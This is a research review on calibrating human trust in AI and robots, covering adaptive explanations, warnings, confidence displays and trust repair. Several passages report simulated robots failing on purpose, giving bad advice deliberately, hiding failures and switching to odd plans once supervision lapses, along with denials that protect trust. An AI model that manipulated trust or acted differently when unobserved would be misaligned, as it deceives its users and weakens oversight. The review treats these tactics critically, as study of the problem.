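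They then let the simulated robot fail deliberately, and cut the reward from 1 to 0.3 for moving a bottle. The robot now began with the can, to test how much the person trusted it. If the person intervened, trust was already low and the robot went on to the glass. If the person didn't intervene, the robot failed with the bottles on purpose, so that the person would probably stop it when it reached for the glass.

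Deliberately failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the person intervenes at the glass by at least 0.9 / 7.8, or 12 percentage points. Deliberate failure looks attractive here partly because the reward for each bottle is so small. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

The argument for deliberate failure is that the team does better. In 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the robot that maximised performance averaged −1.36 points, and one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. This is good evidence that more trust isn't always better, but weaker evidence for deliberate failure, because the study didn't compare this robot with one that maximised performance without failing on purpose, and no people took part.

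The argument against this method is that the failures are deceptive. They falsely teach the person that the robot is bad with bottles to make them careful about the glass. The person might go on moving bottles by hand for weeks. The method also depends on people not expecting the robot to deceive them, an assumption that Chen and colleagues state. Someone who discovered the trick would have reason to doubt every later failure, and probably the successes too. If the person doesn't step in after the dropped bottles and the robot breaks the glass, the earlier failures could also make the loss of trust greater. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a severe robot failure reduced trust more when it followed a mild failure than when it followed another severe one.

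Saying "I may drop this" seems better in almost every way, because the warning is true, concerns the right object and sacrifices no bottles. The person only has to believe that the chance of success is below 75 per cent. The arm in the study couldn't speak and had to keep reaching for objects until the table was clear, so it couldn't warn the person or leave the glass to them. Most real systems can do at least one of these.

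A warning might still fail, since the drivers in Kraus and colleagues' experiment remembered theirs but trusted the car as much as drivers who hadn't been warned. But the robot would give its warning just as it reached for the glass, when the person could act on it. If the warning doesn't work, the robot can demonstrate a real weakness, as Lee and colleagues' robot did by hovering over an item it couldn't pick up. Nobody has shown that faking a weakness works better than giving a warning or demonstrating a real weakness.

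### When looking reliable pays

The trust-maximising robot in Chen and colleagues' simulation also reached for the glass first, but for a different reason. The person was most likely to intervene at the start, and so would not see the robot drop the glass. Maximising trust led the robot to keep its worst failure out of sight, though nobody had programmed it to hide anything.

Rewarding only the team's results doesn't remove the problem. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They compared the assumption that people with low trust ignore the advice with the assumption that they do the opposite. Under the second assumption, if someone follows the advice only 10 per cent of the time, bad advice produces the right action 90 per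 cent of the time. The simulated robot therefore gave bad advice on purpose, which also kept trust low enough for the strategy to keep working.

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) found the same behaviour in a simulated card game and warned that trust would collapse if the person discovered it. Both results depend on the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what a robot says, which neither paper tested on people. The results still show that a planner will exploit its model of human trust, including the model's mistakes.

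Guo and colleagues' remedy was a bonus for every action that raised trust, with the bonus shrinking as the mission went on. It worked in their simulation without much loss of performance, because the only way to gain trust there was to give correct advice. Outside the simulation, systems can gain trust in easier ways. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AI agents can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without being competent, and argues that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, not maximum acceptance. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends on a high note. A trust bonus would reward all of these methods as readily as good advice.

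Trust can also help indirectly, by reducing supervision. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot whose supervisor watches less as trust grows. Early on, the robot behaves as the supervisor expects or explains itself, even if this is slower. Later it switches to more efficient plans that might look strange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected plan takes 10 minutes and the efficient one takes 6, but a supervisor who sees the efficient one stops it, which brings the total to 20. If the supervisor watches 80 per cent of the time, the efficient plan takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 6 = 17.2 minutes on average, so the robot should follow the expected plan. If the supervisor watches 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 7.4 minutes and the robot should switch.

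This is sensible if, as Zahedi and colleagues assume, the robot understands the task correctly. If it doesn't, the strange-looking plan may be a mistake, made just when the supervisor has stopped watching. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from staff vetting to AI, describes a similar danger with language models, where a history of mostly accurate answers could let one very damaging falsehood go unnoticed. Both problems can occur without any intention to deceive.

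A better reward would depend on whether the person's trust is accurate. Lee and colleagues' controller had a reward like this, earning points when people's expectations of the robot matched its real chances of success. A robot can't raise that score by making people too confident. But if the robot supplies the figure for its real chances, it can raise its score by overstating its ability. Separate tests should measure those chances, and they need to include the wine glass as well as the bottles.

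## Adjusting trust while the work goes on

An AI's reliability can change long after a person has got used to it. A system that adjusts trust during the work therefore repeats the same loop from start to finish:

1. It estimates the person's trust from a rating or from their behaviour.
2. It estimates how likely the AI is to be right on this particular case.
3. It subtracts the AI's chance of being right from the person's trust.
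4. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it acts to lower or raise trust. Otherwise it leaves the person alone.
5. It checks whether the person's reliance changed, then starts again.

Suppose a doctor's trust in a diagnostic program is 0.90, but the program is right about only 60 per cent of rashes. The gap of 0.30 exceeds a threshold of 0.15, so the program displays reasons for doubt. The adjustment has worked if the doctor then rejects the program's next wrong diagnosis and accepts its next right one. A doctor who rejects both has become more suspicious but no better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones.

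The final check is easy to get wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. A system that counts only this will treat any fall in an over-trusting person's reliance as a success, even if they are now rejecting good advice. The system also has to find out, at least some of the time, which advice was right.

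### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more misplaced trust but also causes more false alarms. Suppose errors in the estimated gap follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Threshold | Steps with a false alarm, if the person is perfectly calibrated | Steps with no action, if the person's true gap is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 16% |

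When the system should intervene depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If a needless intervention does harm C and a needed one brings a benefit of B, the system should act when the probability that the person needs it is above C / (B + C). For example, if a needed warning saves 20 minutes and a needless one wastes 1 minute, the system should warn at any probability above about 5 per cent. But needless warnings also lead people to skip the next one. If that raises the total loss to 10 minutes, the probability has to be above about 33 per cent.

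### Matching the explanation to the person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether this kind of adjustment leads to better decisions. The doctors in their study had accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and rejected more right ones when it was low. The researchers therefore changed what the assistant showed at those moments, based on the trust rating from the previous problem.

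When trust was below 5 out of 10, the assistant added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which kept the answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. In one case, the assistant diagnosed laryngitis but noted that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

Other participants saw an explanation on every problem or on none. Each group had 30 members of the public answering science questions or 20 doctors making diagnoses. The science task had two versions, one with an assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and one with an overconfident assistant. Compared with no explanations, the adaptive ones had these effects across the three settings:

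| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error they were meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

These gains apply only to disagreements that arose while trust was low or high, and they were smaller across all disagreements. Participants who received both kinds of explanation, each at the right time, made the most accurate decisions overall.

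Showing explanations every time was less helpful and sometimes harmful. The doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. With the overconfident assistant, highly trusting people did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw no explanations, perhaps because they stopped reading the counter-explanations closely.

A forced 10-second pause before the final answer also reduced errors when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking helped little. The message was false, since the assistant did no extra reasoning.

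The size of these effects is uncertain. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated results person by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough relevant decisions at low or high trust to measure over-reliance or under-reliance, and most had fewer than five with enough to measure the two added together. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so some of their benefit may have come from the extra time to think. Still, the effects mostly went in the same direction for doctors and the public, which is encouraging.

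The results also held in a further test, with 30 people per group, in which a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, gave the advice. Adapting to trust reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65 to 44 per cent and over-reliance at high trust from 56 to 42 per cent. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58 to 68 per cent.

This method takes into account how much the person trusts the AI but not how reliable the AI is. It worked because the simulated assistants were right only 64 to 71 per cent of the time, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too high. The same rule could do harm with a better AI. Suppose a counter-explanation makes people reject 14 more of every 100 wrong answers, as in the language-model test, but also 4 more of every 100 right ones, which is an invented figure. If there are two options and the AI is right in 55 of 100 disagreements, the person gains about six right answers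 and loses two. If the AI is right in 95, the person gains less than one and loses about four. With these figures, counter-explanations help only if the AI is right in less than 78 per cent of disagreements.

The method also requires a trust rating after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to replace these ratings with five formulas based on features such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems or a running average of its successes. They developed the formulas on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The best had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust. A system would score 0.5 if half its alarms were false and it missed half the real cases.

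Asking people to rate their trust is therefore still the best option when they have time to answer, as a doctor could after each case but a driver can't before each bend. Giving ratings did not seem to change how participants behaved. Those who gave them were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who never did.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are true

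In the main experiments, the language model GPT-4o wrote the supporting explanations, with instructions to be convincing even if it did not believe the answer. People could therefore see equally confident arguments for right and wrong diagnoses.

If such explanations were equally persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong, they would only make people accept its answers more often. For example, if they made people 20 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, under-reliance would fall by 20 points and over-reliance would rise by 20, so the sum would stay the same. In the experiments the sum fell, so people did not accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. But participants also learned the correct answer after every problem. Without such feedback, people may judge explanations less well, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

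In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that explanations do not reliably help people tell when a system will fail. They also warn that a response people prefer at the time can lead them to rely too much on the system later. Designers should therefore judge an explanation partly by the decisions people make after seeing it, including decisions on problems that come without an explanation.

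The language-model test suggests a better source of counter-explanations. LLaMA answered each question ten times and gave the most common answer. It showed a counter-explanation only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer, so a counter-explanation indicated that the model's answers had varied. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4o wrote an objection to every answer, however certain the answer was.

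Adapting explanations to trust also raises an ethical objection, because a system that gives reasons it might be wrong only to people who trust it hides those reasons from everyone else. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that selective explanation won't suit every setting, and recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust. Designers could also let anyone see both kinds of explanation on request, which would keep the benefit of good timing without hiding anything.

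### Cues triggered by what people do

A system can sometimes detect over-reliance without measuring trust, by noticing when people let the machine do a job they would do better themselves. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the picture themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather but 50 per cent in a thunderstorm. Participants had been told that people averaged 75 per cent.

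The system gave a cue when someone chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Waiting for a second instance reduces false alarms. Suppose a careful person chooses automatic inspection at 20 per cent of checkpoints in the storm, perhaps to save time, and an over-trusting person does so at 80 per cent. A cue after every such choice would interrupt the careful person each time. Waiting for a second instance would interrupt them at only 7 per cent of checkpoints and still cue the over-trusting person at 77 per cent.

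All participants could see and hear the storm, and an on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. Yet those without cues inspected only 22 per cent of checkpoints themselves in the storm, not significantly more than the 15 per cent in good weather. Among those who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share of checkpoints they inspected themselves rose from 17 to 63 per cent. A warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes had weaker effects, and participants given these cues inspected 37 to 42 per cent themselves.

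Accuracy in the storm was 72 per cent with the written message and 60 per cent without cues, but it did not differ significantly among the five groups. The gain is probably still real. Participants were right about 88 per cent of the time when they inspected by hand in the storm, so inspecting 63 per cent of the checkpoints by hand should give an accuracy of about 74 per cent, and inspecting 22 per cent should give about 58 per cent. A measure of how well participants told potholes from clean road also improved significantly with the written message.

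People can stop noticing weaker cues after repeated warnings. Between the tenth and fifteenth checkpoints, the share of participants who triggered the written message fell from 45 to 7 per cent, while the share who triggered the cartoon drone rose from 47 to 63 per cent. Most people in the drone group were therefore still over-relying after several warnings. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked better because it mentioned the person's choice, which indicated what they could do differently.

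These results come from the 116 of 194 participants who got far enough to be analysed. The researchers also knew in advance when people would do better than the drone. A real system would have to estimate that, perhaps from practice sessions.

### Running the whole loop with a chatbot

The chatbot in *CRiDiT* recorded estimates of the person's trust and its own trustworthiness at every step. Fifteen people used it, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks. A researcher secretly made some of its answers worse or better, and scored each change to update the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. The estimate of the person's trust depended mostly on whether they accepted the answers, and partly on their ratings.

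People's estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 drops in the machine's estimated trustworthiness. Some people may not have noticed the flaw, and others may have considered it unimportant for the task. One participant said misused legal terms destroyed trust in professional work, while others tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions.

A fixed warning to verify the output also had almost no visible effect. When it appeared alone, estimated trust stayed the same at 21 of 26 steps where the person was over-trusting. The study had no control group, so this doesn't prove the warning was useless. But the thresholds were so low that 103 of the 144 steps called for some action, and people have little reason to keep reading a message that appears most of the time.

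One cause was that the researchers set the machine's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general-knowledge test, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. The system therefore classified all 15 people as under-trusting before they had asked it anything. Starting from a score on the actual task would have been better, as would waiting for some evidence before classifying anyone.

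The thresholds also did not lead to more action where the risk seemed higher. Legal work had the lowest threshold, 0.06, because mistakes there seemed most serious, but it triggered action least often (64 per cent of steps, against 82 per cent for financial work) because the gaps were smaller. Raising the threshold to 0.15 for every task would have cut the overall rate to 49 per cent, and raising it to 0.30 would have cut it to 9 per cent. Designers should therefore look at the gaps in a pilot study before choosing a threshold.

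When people trusted the chatbot too much, correcting its answer narrowed the gap between their trust and its trustworthiness in all six cases, while adding an explanation did so in only one of four. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers counted each correction as evidence that the chatbot had become more trustworthy. Still, when someone trusts a bad answer, the best response may be to improve the answer.

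### Showing confidence and evidence

An AI can help people adjust their trust by stating its confidence in each answer, but AI systems are often overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw an AI's confidence, predicted whether its answer was right, and then found out. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was too high for some participants and too low for others. For one group it was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

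People with the overconfident AI improved from 55 per cent correct in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten, about the same as people whose AI did not have this bias. When the AI's confidence was reversed, accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of participants had not learned to use that signal by the end.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

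log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much its stated confidence influences them. After each result, both change in proportion to how surprised the person was. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so a typical person thought an AI that was 90 per cent confident had an 89 per cent chance of being right. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18, one wrong answer at that confidence would lower the person's estimate to 76 per cent, while one right answer would raise it only to 90 per cent.

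The experiment made learning easier than it usually is. Participants received feedback every time, and the AI's confidence differed so clearly between right and wrong answers that a perfect observer would have scored 97 per cent. People who rarely find out whether the AI was right can't correct for overconfidence in this way, so the AI's stated confidence needs to be accurate from the start.

People can't tell what to check from a confidence percentage alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a 2026 review, recommends that an AI also explain why its confidence is low. But *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that constantly monitoring such information adds to people's workload. It describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely someone is to rely on the AI with and without a confidence cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether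 to show the cue.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, varied how much evidence people saw. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, and a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. The robot could show its recommendation alone, add a bar showing the danger its sensor had detected, or add seven thermal images as well.

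Extra evidence mattered here because knowing the robot's reliability was not enough to tell people when to follow its advice. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20. With a 30 per cent chance that a recommendation to wear light armour was wrong, following it took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average. Even someone with perfectly calibrated trust should have worn heavy armour unless the robot was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The thermal images could show them which recommendations were safe to follow.

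Using data from 196 people, Akash and colleagues built a controller that inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot, and workload from how long they took to decide. It then chose how much information to show at each building. Designers set how much weight it gave to good decisions relative to speed. In tests with 100 and 97 people, always showing the images produced the best decisions but the slowest responses, and the controller's results fell between those of the simplest and fullest displays. When good decisions had a 91 per cent weight, people made better but slower decisions than with the sensor bar alone.

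### Learning whose answer to follow

Another approach is to let an algorithm learn from past results which answers deserve trust. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, used a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It works like a gambler who chooses among several machines and has clues about which will pay out this time:

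1. It looks at the case, the AI's answer and the person's answer.
2. It predicts which answer will earn the most reward.
3. It marks opinions that match its prediction as worth trusting and the rest as doubtful.
4. It learns the reward and updates its predictions.

One version, called LinUCB, adds a bonus to each answer's estimated reward, and the bonus is larger when the estimate is more uncertain. Suppose it estimates a reward of 0.60 for "benign" with a bonus of 0.05, and 0.55 for "cancerous" with a bonus of 0.15. It would choose "cancerous" (0.70 against 0.65), partly to gather more information about that answer. This kind of exploration may be acceptable for film recommendations, but a hospital would need to limit it.

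Henrique and Santos ran three such algorithms on data from earlier studies of speed dating, the risk posed by released defendants, and bowel examinations. They report that the best algorithm for each task raised total reward by 10 to 38 per cent. In the bowel examinations, a correct diagnosis added a point and a wrong one subtracted a point. Doctors advised by the AI scored 5,979 points, which corresponds to 85 per cent accuracy. The best algorithm scored 7,858, which corresponds to about 96 per cent.

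These gains may be overstated. The 8,619 diagnoses came from only 504 videos, so each video appeared about 17 times and the algorithm may have learned some of the answers from earlier appearances. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and one scored about 75 per cent on the bowel examinations, worse than the doctors without AI. The method also needs prompt and accurate feedback, but a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

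No one used the indicator while making decisions in that study. *Dynamic Trust Calibration* (Henrique, 2026) then reports experiments with 500 participants in several groups, in which performance improved significantly when the indicator was available in real time. This is much better evidence that people can benefit from the indicator. But it is in effect a second AI adviser, so people also have to learn when to trust it.

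### When the system overcorrects

A system that reacts too strongly can push trust back and forth. Suppose the AI's reliability is 0.70 and the system sends a message whenever a person's trust differs from that by more than 0.10, so the acceptable range is 0.60 to 0.80. Each message moves trust by 0.30. If a person's trust is 0.85, a warning lowers it to 0.55, which is too low, so the system reassures them and their trust returns to 0.85. Each message should move trust by no more than 0.20, the width of the acceptable range, so that trust doesn't jump from one side of the range to the other.

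Delays make the problem worse. If each warning lowers trust by 0.20 but takes effect one step late, a person whose trust starts at 0.95 may get two warnings before the first takes effect, and end up at 0.55.

CRiDiT had a delay of this kind. Its estimate of the machine fell before the participant saw the flawed answer, but its estimate of the person's trust could change only after they rated it. In one legal session, logged over-trust was 0.38, then fell to 0.16 at the next step, when the participant reacted. A system that acted at once would have intervened to lower trust that was about to fall anyway.

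The system could prevent some of this by waiting for the person's response before acting again, or by making smaller corrections. But both make it slower to deal with real over-trust, which is a serious drawback in a car.

There is little evidence about how often such swings happen. Akash and colleagues' controller sometimes changed the display rapidly from one building to the next, but they had built its model from data on people who saw the same display throughout a mission, so the model could not predict how the changes would affect people. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that people's behaviour will settle. In *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, Okamura (2020) later tested cues in conditions that alternated between encouraging over-trust and under-trust, and reports that the cues still worked. But the conditions kept changing in that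 experiment, whereas a test for overcorrection would keep the machine's reliability constant and measure whether people's reliance settled.

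## Repairing trust after an error

People usually trust an AI less after it makes a mistake, and often they are right to. Raising their trust again helps them only if it has fallen below what the system deserves, so that should be established first. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) defines trust repair as an act by which an autonomous system raises someone's trust after doing something that lowered it. By that definition, even a lie that raised trust would count as repair, whether or not the system deserved that trust.

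Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, used a task that shows why this matters. Participants either sent simulated hospital robots to deliver medicine alone or steered them by hand. A robot that succeeded alone earned 50 points and one that failed lost 100, while a delivery by hand always earned 30. The robots succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending one alone earned an average of

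0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Steering by hand therefore earned 17.5 points more, and sending a robot alone would have been worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time. Participants who lost trust and took over were making the better choice, though it was more work, and a message that persuaded them to send the robot alone again would have lowered their scores.

### What each strategy claims

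*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (De Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) lists 15 ways to repair trust. Some are dishonest, such as insisting that no error occurred. Most of the others are versions of the first five methods in this table. The sixth comes from a 2024 experiment.

| Strategy | What the system claims | When the claim is honest |
|---|---|---|
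| Apology | It was at fault and regrets it | It did cause the error |
| Explanation | The error happened for a particular reason | It knows the reason |
| Promise | It will do better | Something has changed, or will before the next attempt |
| Denial | It was not at fault | Something else caused the error |
| Blame | A particular person or thing was at fault | The evidence points there |
| Model update | Its software has changed | The new version does better at this task |

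### Failures of ability and failures of integrity

How well an apology repairs trust depends on the kind of fault it admits. Admitting a lack of skill does limited damage because skills can improve, but admitting to having hidden a defect confirms that the system can't be trusted to report the next one. In a taxi-dispatching experiment, apologies from an automated system repaired trust better after failures of ability than after failures of integrity. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming an outside cause repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least.

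Moral trust and trust in performance may also fall separately. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a robot's violation clearly lowered participants' moral trust, but the change in their trust in its performance was not significant (p = 0.07). The analysis included only 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real fall in trust in performance.

People can mistake a communication failure for unwillingness to help. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes a search exercise in which researchers deliberately interrupted communication with two robots. One participant complained that a robot "didn't come to help us", although it had not received the call, and said that trust, once broken, was gone.

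Webb, Huang and colleagues tested what an explanation does in such a case. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, which at one point declined to help for 30 seconds because it was getting someone else out of the building. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout:

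| | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial fall in trust, but trust recovered almost completely afterwards. Perhaps players needed to see the robot return and work normally before they believed its explanation. On a longer questionnaire, however, scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.79 points) as without it (6.35 points), though only the fall without it was statistically significant.

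Here the robot had a good reason that players couldn't see, so their trust had fallen too low and an explanation was the right response. A real failure of integrity needs more than an explanation. If an AI tutor has been steering pupils towards whatever keeps them clicking, its assurance that it has stopped is worth little, because they doubt its honesty. Its designers have to change what it is built to do, and someone else should check that they have.

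### How much the messages help

After every failed delivery in Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that trust is either high or low and infers which from whether the person sends the robot out alone. The model gave these probabilities:

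| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial preserved trust best, but it can't be used honestly when the robot is at fault. Of the two explanations, the short one did better when trust was high and the long one when it was low. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone's trust is high, the probability that it is high afterwards is 0.66 with a short explanation (0.8 × 0.83) and 0.61 with a long one (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.10). The long explanation is better when the initial chance of high trust is below about 53 per cent.

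These figures are rough because the analysis covered only 16 people with 60 deliveries each, which left at most about 240 failures to divide among four messages and two levels of trust. Every robot gave a message after a failure, so the study can't show whether any message was better than none. Only the long explanations mentioned a remedy, such as a member of staff cleaning the camera, and that may have mattered more than the extra detail.

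Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, did include a group that received no message. The 300 participants judged an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals, half of them familiar and half obscure or invented. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 per cent in the next ten and 80 per cent in the last ten. Before the last ten, the other groups saw an apology, a denial, a promise or a notice that the model had been updated.

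The update notice worked best, raising final trust by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale compared with no message. The published differences imply that an apology added about 0.3 points, a promise added almost nothing and a denial took away 0.2 to 0.3. The apology's advantage was statistically significant only over denial.

After the update notice, participants trusted the AI more than they had in the first ten trials, although it was no more accurate than it had been then, so the notice may have led to over-trust. The AI did improve at the time of the notice, so the experiment can't show how long trust would have lasted if the notice had been false. Some participants said they regained trust only because they also saw better answers.

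Denial seems to protect trust when people can't tell whether it is true, which is also when a false denial can do the most harm. It worked well for the delivery robot, which named another cause, such as wrong room information, that participants had no way of checking. It worked badly for the image classifier, which named no cause, and participants had just watched it mislabel familiar shapes and animals.

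A fault can also lower people's trust in the AI on tasks the fault doesn't affect. Pareek and colleagues found that the odds of someone accepting the AI's label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Judging the AI on unfamiliar pictures by how it did on familiar ones is reasonable if it is about equally good at both. Otherwise, an explanation should make clear which tasks the fault affects.

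Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies of robots, with 3,763 participants, that compared trust repair with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The delivery study is consistent with this, since one success was about twice as likely as the best message to restore low trust.

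### When the failures continue

An earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), tested what happens when a robot keeps making mistakes. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot co-worker, and the repair strategies tested were apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None fully restored trust after three violations, and Robert told the University of Michigan that this might be a limit on repair. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites the result as support for a "three strikes" limit.

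Webb, Huang and colleagues point out that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover. Trust probably should not have recovered anyway. In a related warehouse experiment, a robot made three mistakes while it and the participant loaded ten boxes. Someone who trusts such a robot less at the end than at the beginning has correctly learned that it makes mistakes.

The result matters more for a robot that has since improved. In a summary from UMSI, the university's information school, Esterwood warned that people may never give such a robot the chance to show that it has improved. The delivery study suggests the same problem, since low trust never became high after a delivery by hand. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain trust.

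### Goodwill as a running balance

One mistake may matter less between partners who have worked together well for months. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues explain this with relationship equity, the running balance of goodwill between partners. They suggest measuring it as the area under a graph of the running total, so that goodwill built up early counts for more. Suppose two robots have each reached a total of 4 after eight exchanges with a person. The first robot's total went 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, which adds up to an area of 26, while the second's went 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which adds up to 10. The theory predicts that the person will forgive the first robot more readily for the same mistake.

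The idea comes from research on couples, which found that relationships did better when positive behaviour kept outweighing negative behaviour. Studies of human teams found that the ratio of positive to negative behaviour predicted members' satisfaction and the team's performance. These findings give the theory reasonable support among people. For robots, de Visser and colleagues make ten predictions but leave most of them for others to test.

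Some later evidence seems to point the other way. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had participants build block structures with a human or a robot partner that made a mistake in the second round. Participants trusted the human more at the start, but that trust fell further after the mistake. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, only trust in the robot returned to its initial level. In the table-clearing experiment by Chen and colleagues, failures also lowered trust more when it was high.

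These findings don't refute the theory, because trust can be high before any goodwill has built up. Guo's participants had completed only one round with their partner. A proper test would compare partners who are trusted equally but have worked together for different lengths of time.

A friendly but incompetent robot could build up so much goodwill that people would forgive mistakes that ought to worry them. De Visser and colleagues therefore pair trust repair with trust dampening. A system can dampen trust by warning that conditions are beyond its abilities, admitting low confidence or asking for help. It should also dampen trust after a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed.

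The choice between warning people and repairing trust depends partly on whether the system can predict the failure. If it can, it can warn the person first and refer back to the warning afterwards. If the failure came as a surprise, the system may need to repair trust. An honest warning lowers trust without deceiving anyone, unlike failing on purpose, but repeated false warnings could lower trust in a system that is working well.

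### Whether trust has to be fully restored

Webb and Hunt argue that teams in dangerous, changing conditions should aim for "satisficing" trust, meaning trust that is good enough for the task. They base this on the fact that the trust a task requires can change even when trust itself does not. A slow rover mapping an empty building can work alone with little risk, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians cannot. When trust falls short, the team can therefore either raise it or lower the amount the task requires, for example by having a person steer.

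People who trust a good machine too little underuse it, which is the case for always restoring trust after an error. But restoring trust normally means returning it to its level before the error, which may have been too high. Repair also takes attention, which a firefighter can't easily spare in the middle of a search.

"Good enough" needs an upper limit as well, since a person's trust can be more than enough for the task and still be more than the system deserves. Suppose that all three can be expressed as chances of success, which is difficult in practice:

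- If the system deserves less trust than the task requires, reduce its autonomy, whatever the person thinks of it.
- If the person trusts it more than it deserves, dampen their trust.
- If it deserves enough trust for the task but the person trusts it too little to use it, repair their trust.
- If the person's trust lies between what the task requires and what the system deserves, carry on.

The first rule applies to the delivery robots because they deserved 75 per cent trust and the task required 87 per cent. No apology or explanation, however good, could have changed that.

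Satisficing is the better rule during urgent work, but it could leave trust too low for months if nobody revisits it. Someone who trusts a robot at 0.70 when it deserves 0.95 may finish today's task and still waste hours checking the robot. Webb and Hunt's framework includes a review after the mission, which is a good time to correct this. They have not yet tested the framework as a whole, so there is no direct evidence that teams using it do better.

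### What to do after an error

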